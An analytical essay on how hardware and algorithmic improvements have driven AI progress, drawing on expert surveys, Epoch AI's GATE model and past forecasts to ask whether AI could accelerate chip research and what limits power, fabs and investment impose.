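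The hardware adjustment also contains a small error. Gundlach and colleagues cite a source reporting that performance per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year, which means dividing by 1.3, but they treated this as a 30 per cent fall in cost and divided by 1.43. Correcting the error raises the estimates for algorithmic progress to about 3.5 and 3.6. Either way, algorithmic progress did more than hardware to make a given level of ability cheaper.

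The cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that adjusting for this rising cost roughly halves the rate at which GPQA-Diamond scores improved. The adjustment made much less difference for mathematics and programming. It also made no difference on GPQA-Diamond when the analysis was limited to the seven record-setting models, but price rose with release date in that group, so their effects are hard to separate.

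### Some methods only pay off at large scale

This kind of accounting assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every model. If some methods help large models much more than small ones, then part of the gain from better methods depends on having hardware good enough to train large models.

Mixture-of-experts models are a possible example. They divide a network into many parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text, whereas a dense model uses the whole network every time. Gundlach and colleagues found that dense open-weight models were the cheapest way to get low scores on GPQA-Diamond, while mixture-of-experts models were increasingly the cheapest way to get high ones. They suggest that each expert must be a certain size to be useful, and that sending text to the right expert adds overhead that the benefits don't offset in a small model.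 They also warn that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

Distillation depends on scale more directly, because the small model learns from a larger model's answers. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress, although someone has to pay for the larger model first.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by several of the same researchers, provides more direct evidence. Ho and colleagues' earlier work implied that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To check this, the researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time. Together with estimates from other studies, these experiments explained a saving of less than 100-fold. The researchers found most of the missing improvement when they compared designs at several sizes. The advantage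 of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, over the older design it replaced grew with compute.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a new design halves the compute a small model needs, and this factor of two doubles every time the training run grows tenfold. In a run a million times larger, the design cuts the compute 128-fold. The design would seem almost unimportant to someone who tested it only in small models. Someone who looked only at the largest models might attribute the whole gain to a clever idea, even though it also required the hardware for the larger run.

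The researchers had to extrapolate far beyond the sizes they had trained, so the exact division is uncertain. But if they are broadly right, slower hardware would also have reduced the benefit of new methods. It might have delayed the methods themselves, since researchers need many experiments to discover what works.

### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked researchers how slower hardware progress would have affected AI in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). It told them that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 over the previous ten years, then asked them to estimate how much less progress AI would have made if the cost had fallen by only a factor of 5, "around half as far on a log scale". It also asked about having half as much of four other inputs. The group repeated the exercise in its *2022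 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

In 2016 only 64 people answered the question about hardware. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, but each saw a random selection of questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, conducted in 2023, which received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Slower hardware again had the largest estimated effect of the five.

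The ranking partly reflects the survey's choice to ask about cuts of different sizes. In the hardware question, a dollar buys a quarter as much computing by the end of the imagined decade as it really did, while the questions on researcher effort and funding describe cuts of only half. Hardware would probably look less important relative to the other factors if all the cuts had been the same size.

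The answers also are not shares of a whole, as the 2022 medians add up to 220 per cent. The total can exceed 100 per cent because a project that loses either its chips or its programmers may lose most of its results. A median of 60 per cent for hardware therefore does not mean that hardware accounts for 60 per cent of progress.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The 2016 hardware question gave 75 per cent as the answer for someone who thought progress was proportional to computing per dollar, and 20 per cent as another possible answer. Scaling laws suggest that progress is closer to proportional to the logarithm of compute. If so, even if cheaper hardware had been the only source of progress, the slower fall in cost would have reduced progress by 1 − ln 5 ÷ ln 20, or 46 per cent, which is lower than both medians.

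Grace and colleagues found an unexpectedly large number of answers of exactly 0 or 100 per cent in the 2023 survey, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. People asked to name the year when AI would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task gave a date 17 years away on average. People asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave answers that implied 34 years.

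About 15 per cent of the people invited in 2023 took part, and the share working in industry was only 61 per cent as large among respondents as among non-respondents. This underrepresentation matters more for the hardware question than for most others, because people in industry are more likely to have used the largest clusters.

People can also be wrong about their own experience of a technology. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, points to its early 2025 study, in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. It is even harder to imagine how a decade might have gone differently for a whole field. The survey also did not tell respondents whether to assume that companies would have spent the same amount on chips.

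Another survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), asked about more computing power instead of less. In it, 51 per cent of participants thought that unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of AI progress. Almost half therefore expected a smaller effect, presumably because ideas, data or people would then hold progress back. Researchers seem to regard hardware as necessary for AI, but not as the only limit on how fast it advances.

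### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

Experiments, accounting and surveys all support the view that computing power matters a great deal and that it needs good methods to be useful. Their estimates of hardware's contribution seem to differ sharply.

The survey question makes it possible to compare them. Training compute grew 4.4-fold a year from 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, or about 2.7 million-fold over ten years. The assumption that progress is proportional to the logarithm of compute fits the recent record fairly well, since Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year while training compute has multiplied. If hardware had become only 5 times cheaper instead of 20, and developers had spent the same amount, their largest training runs would have been a quarter of the size. On that assumption, progress would have been about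 9 per cent lower (ln 4 ÷ ln 2,700,000). The researchers' median answers were 50 and 60 per cent.

Most of that gap could come from what developers would have done about the higher price:

| Effect of a 1% higher price | Final training runs would be smaller by a factor of | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% less computing bought (spending unchanged) | 4 | 9% |
| 2% less | 16 | 19% |
| 3% less | 64 | 28% |
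| 5% less | about 1,000 | 47% |

The survey answers are plausible only if buyers would have cut back very sharply, or if slower hardware would also have held back new methods. Both were probably true to some extent when researchers had small budgets and relied on gaming cards. The effect may be weaker today, because companies competing to build the best model might respond to more expensive chips by spending more. The loss could then be smaller than 9 per cent.

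No one has measured how strongly developers respond to the price of computing, and knowing this would improve estimates of how much hardware has driven AI more than further data on chip prices or training runs would. The closest available test is China's loss of access to the best chips. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders, which seems to favour smaller estimates of hardware's role. But they could rent foreign chips and learn from American models, and neither would have helped if hardware had improved more slowly everywhere.

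## Forecasting models: whether AI will speed up hardware in turn

Better chips have made AI more useful, and AI now brings chip companies large sums to spend on improving chips further. If AI also takes over part of the research, hardware could improve faster than it would with human engineers alone, but there is little evidence that AI's own research has sped up progress so far. Forecasts depend heavily on how much extra research speeds up progress, which nobody has measured well.

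### Better designs, better manufacturing and more fabs

A better chip design reaches customers soonest, because existing fabs can make it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that fabs can start printing a new design within weeks. Making enough of the new chips to match the world's existing stock of AI chips would take about another twelve months, judging by the growth in Nvidia's sales, or about eight months at the pace of 2025, when the stock tripled. Before printing can start, Nvidia's engineers need a year or more to produce the design, and AI might shorten that stage most.

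Improvements in manufacturing take longer. A new lithography machine helps only after ASML has built it and a chip maker has installed it and learned to use it. Davidson and colleagues allow months to bring new technology into fabs, which seems optimistic for major changes. TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to use the High-NA machines that Intel already uses in production.

New fabs usually take even longer. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might change the economy, cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. Until robots can build fabs, AI can do little to shorten this beyond improving the planning.

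### How GATE models hardware research

GATE follows the whole loop. Investment buys chips and research, more computing power lets AI do more of the economy's work, and the extra output pays for more investment. With its default values, the hardware part is

yearly growth in computing per dollar = 0.192 × *H*<sup>−0.0769</sup> × *R*<sup>0.14</sup>.

*H* is the number of calculations a year that one dollar of hardware provides, initially 10<sup>18</sup>. *R* is the world's yearly spending on hardware research, initially $100 billion. These values give growth of 27.5 per cent a year (continuously compounded). The negative exponent makes progress harder as chips improve, as in Bloom and colleagues' equation. The returns parameter, 0.14, sets how much extra spending helps.

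The $100 billion is a rough guess. Epoch AI started from the $17.5 billion that Intel spent on research in 2022 and assumed that about 100 companies do significant hardware research, with the second-largest spending half as much as Intel, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. That adds up to about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up. The model allows values from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

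The returns parameter has an even weaker basis. It starts from an estimate of 0.4 for research on the chess program Stockfish, which Epoch AI chose because the data were unusually good. GATE multiplies this by 0.35 because research labour grows more slowly than spending. Ten times the spending buys only about 2.2 times the labour (10<sup>0.35</sup>), which makes progress 1.38 times as fast (2.2<sup>0.4</sup>). Stockfish is a poor guide to improving chips because work on a chess program requires no test wafers or new factory equipment.

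The table shows what a tenfold rise in research spending would do, if today's growth rate is 27.5 per cent in every case.

| Returns parameter | Where it comes from | Growth per year after the rise | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | GATE's lowest value | 32% | 2.2 years |
| 0.14 | GATE's default | 38% | 1.8 years |
| 0.4 | The chess estimate, if labour rises as fast as spending | 69% | 1 year |
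| 1 | GATE's highest value | 275% | 3 months |

The highest value is hard to believe for a sudden rise in spending, because the industry could not quickly hire ten times as many good chip engineers. But if companies could rent capable AI researchers at a steady price, ten times the money might buy ten times the research, and the 0.4 row would apply.

With the default value, extra research spending alone raises growth only slightly, as Nvidia's example shows. GATE puts Nvidia's research spending at $5.3 billion in 2022. By late 2026 its research and other running costs had reached about $37 billion a year. If $25 billion of that is research, Nvidia alone has added about a fifth to GATE's starting total. In the equation, that increase raises yearly growth only from 27.5 to 28.2 per cent.

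GATE also leaves out the companies' motives. It assumes a planner who invests to maximise everyone's long-run consumption, so it cannot show whether TSMC would build a fab that might stand empty. An optional setting makes the planner undervalue research, but the model still has no competition or profit margins.

### Whether the gains would build on one another

Suppose AI has taken over all chip research, and the amount of research then rises in step with computing per dollar. Better chips provide more AI researchers, who improve the chips further. Ignoring delays and physical limits, GATE's equation gives these times:

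| Assumption | First tenfold gain | Next tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Research stays at its present level | 9 years | 11 years |
| Research grows with the chips, returns of 0.14 | 8 years | 7 years |
| Research grows with the chips, returns of 0.4 | 6 years | 3 years |

Progress accelerates only if the returns parameter exceeds 0.0769, the exponent that makes research harder. GATE's lowest value for the parameter is below that, so its range includes both a feedback loop that speeds up and one that gradually fades.

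Davidson and colleagues are more confident of acceleration. They cite historical data suggesting that each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar, and anything above one is enough for acceleration. Similarly, in figures from Bloom and colleagues, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research grew 18-fold, or about four doublings.

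They estimate the chance of acceleration separately for each kind of improvement, assuming that AI already does all the work and that regulation or conflict does not get in the way. They call their numbers very rough.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
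| Chip technology | Many months, to change fabs and print new chips | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | Years, to build fabs | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold |

Production has the highest chance because robots that can build factories can also build more robots, so doubling the number of robots can at least double output. But Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over production last.

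The historical figure of five doublings covers all research inputs, including laboratories and test equipment, while AI would at first add only thinking. If thinking accounted for half the effect, doubling it alone would give about 2.5 doublings. The loop would fade only if thinking's share fell below a fifth. This calculation assumes that more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If engineers must wait for a fab to process each batch of test wafers, more AI researchers might soon have little to do.

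*When Machines Improve Machines* presents a counterexample from the writer Ramez Naam. Intel has long used its own faster chips to run the simulations and design software behind the next ones, which produced steady rather than explosive growth. This is good evidence that partial automation doesn't cause a sudden jump, but weaker evidence about full automation, because Intel still needed large teams of engineers.

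Whether rapid progress comes from software alone or needs better chips also affects which companies hold power. If software alone drives it, the owners of existing chips and AI models benefit most. If it needs better chips, Davidson and colleagues expect companies such as ASML and TSMC to have considerable influence, because AI developers could not continue without them.

### What AI does in chip design so far

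Researchers are applying AI to most stages of chip design. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) covers the use of AI to turn a description of a chip into logic, arrange the circuits on silicon, and test and verify the result.

The best-known result comes from a 2021 *Nature* paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google, which reported that their AI method could arrange a chip's main blocks of circuitry in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who needed months. Google used the method for its TPUs. In 2023, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tested a version of it and found that older optimisation techniques often did better. Google's researchers replied that this version had not first been trained on earlier chips, a step their method relies on. Because of this dispute, it is uncertain how much time AI saves even in the most closely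 studied case.

Vendors claim larger benefits. Synopsys said in 2023 that customers of its AI design software had reported more than threefold gains in productivity and up to 25 per cent lower power use, but Synopsys sells the software and these were selected results. In manufacturing, Nvidia said in 2024 that 350 of its H100 systems could replace 40,000 CPU systems for calculating photomask patterns. Most of that gain came from moving existing calculations to GPUs, and Nvidia credited generative AI with only a further doubling of speed.

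Research from 2026 is more ambitious. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that automated systems using general-purpose AI models found chip architectures two to three times better than human-designed baselines. The gain was measured against chosen baselines, not in chips that a company has manufactured and sold. *CHIA* (2026), which presents software for this kind of research, describes earlier achievements as "early and individual points" and says that how best to organise AI-driven design is an open question. *Academia x Industry* (2026) still treats automating layout and verification as an opportunity.

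AI may also let more people design chips. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a student competition, held over two years, in which 776 people used language models to help them design hardware. The competition produced eleven published designs. Having more designers could eventually ease a shortage of engineers. According to an industry forecast, 67,000 American semiconductor jobs will be unfilled by 2030. But students' progress is a poor measure of how much time AI saves experts at Nvidia.

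*Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) offers the opinion that fully autonomous design will be tens to hundreds of times faster than design with people involved. Even if this is right, other stages would limit the benefit. If a chip takes 18 months to design and six months to manufacture and test, making design ten times faster cuts the total from 24 months to about eight. Making it a hundred times faster saves less than two more months.

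### How earlier hardware forecasts turned out

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, argued that hardware progress was too slow for AI to do nearly all human work cheaply by 2043. Computing per dollar had recently grown by about 27 per cent a year, and they calculated that this trend would produce a 38-fold gain over fifteen years. They thought anything from tenfold to 100-fold (17 to 36 per cent a year) was plausible. They doubted that AI would speed this up much, because energy efficiency was approaching physical limits.

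In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant maker Open Philanthropy, made a longer-range forecast of when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares this with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median answers implied a halving every 4.1 years.

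| Forecast or result | Yearly gain in computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, for 2024–2050 | 18% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 27% |
| Cotra, for 2025 onwards | 32% |
| Result: Nvidia's V100 to B200, 16-bit | about 28% |
| Result: average dollar spent on AI chips, 2023–2025 | 49% |

The 49 per cent estimate comes from Epoch AI, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Even the bottom of that interval matches the most optimistic pace Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered. By the same measure, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100, so Nvidia achieved in nine years almost all of the gain they had projected for fifteen.

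Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast looks about right for 16-bit speed, however, and the 49 per cent figure partly reflects 4-bit numbers and the recent switch to Blackwell. They were also right that smaller transistors would contribute less, as the B200 showed. Their forecast seems too low so far, but three years are too few to reject a fifteen-year projection.

Hadshar reports that by 2023, computing per dollar had already passed what both Cotra and the superforecasters had predicted for the middle of the decade, though Cotra's forecast was closer. Part of the gap between them arose because the tournament asked about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Cotra had also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from designing chips specifically for neural networks.

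Yet Cotra had little faith in these hardware forecasts, calling them "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" in the report (quoted in Hadshar). Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that Cotra was close on hardware prices and spending but greatly underestimated the gains from better methods. Cotra expected these to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while later estimates put the gain at about 200 per cent. As a result, Cotra's date for transformative AI now looks decades too late.

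None of the results in the table is evidence that AI research is already speeding up chips. Nvidia introduced Blackwell in 2024, before AI could do much of the design work, and growing demand from AI companies is enough to explain why chips now suit their needs better.

### Power and the physics of transistors

Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, in about two years. That is no slower than building a fab, but demand for power keeps growing. If the computing power of AI chips sold keeps rising 2.5-fold a year and new chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, each year's purchases will need 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's.

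Electricity also limits how cheap computing can become. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the power and cooling for an H100 at about $0.10 an hour, when an hour's use of the chip cost about $2.50 at large scale. If the other $2.40 fell 38-fold while power and cooling stayed at $0.10, the same computing would cost about $0.16, so the total cost would fall only about 15-fold.

The leakage that ended Dennard scaling still limits how far engineers can lower the voltage, and with it the energy each transistor uses. At room temperature, cutting the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold requires changing its control voltage by at least 60 millivolts. Cutting it 10,000-fold therefore requires at least 240 millivolts. New materials and shapes do not remove this limit.

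GATE cites an estimate that conventional chips could eventually perform about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit calculations per joule, roughly 200 times as many as an H100. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect about a 100-fold gain from the current kind of chip. Reaching their millionfold figure would require technology close to a much more distant limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information.

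By default, GATE caps gains in computing per dollar at 100,000-fold, and growth slows as chips approach that ceiling. After the first tenfold gain, growth is a fifth lower than it would otherwise be. But the calculation behind the ceiling uses an energy limit for 4-bit numbers, while the starting point is the H100's 16-bit speed. Using the 16-bit limit would lower the ceiling about tenfold, though it would still fall within GATE's wide range.

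### Fabs, memory and investors' patience

In GATE, rapid expansion costs more because suppliers can't increase production all at once. With illustrative settings, each chip costs about 10 per cent more than normal if the world's stock grows by 10 per cent in a year, and 2.3 times the normal price if the stock doubles. The real stock tripled in 2025 without such a steep rise in prices. It could grow that fast partly because AI chips were taking over capacity from other products, which becomes harder as AI chips use more of that capacity.

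Better processor designs also would not remove every shortage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025.

Investors may be the first to limit growth in computing power, because sustaining the present rate requires rapidly rising spending. The table shows what Nvidia's data-centre sales, now about $430 billion a year, would become if computing power sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year and Nvidia's share of spending stayed the same.

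| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Yearly growth in spending needed | Spending after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 95% | $12 trillion |
| 49% | 68% | $5.7 trillion |
| 100% | 25% | $1.3 trillion |

World output is about $110 trillion a year, so the middle row would mean spending about 5 per cent of it on one company's chips. Spending on that scale is plausible only if AI greatly increases what the economy produces. Faster hardware progress would make the same growth in computing much cheaper, so AI companies have a strong reason to help improve chips.

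If investors lost patience before AI revenue caught up with spending, chip companies would also have less money for research. TSMC, already cautious about building ahead of demand, would have more reason to delay new fabs.
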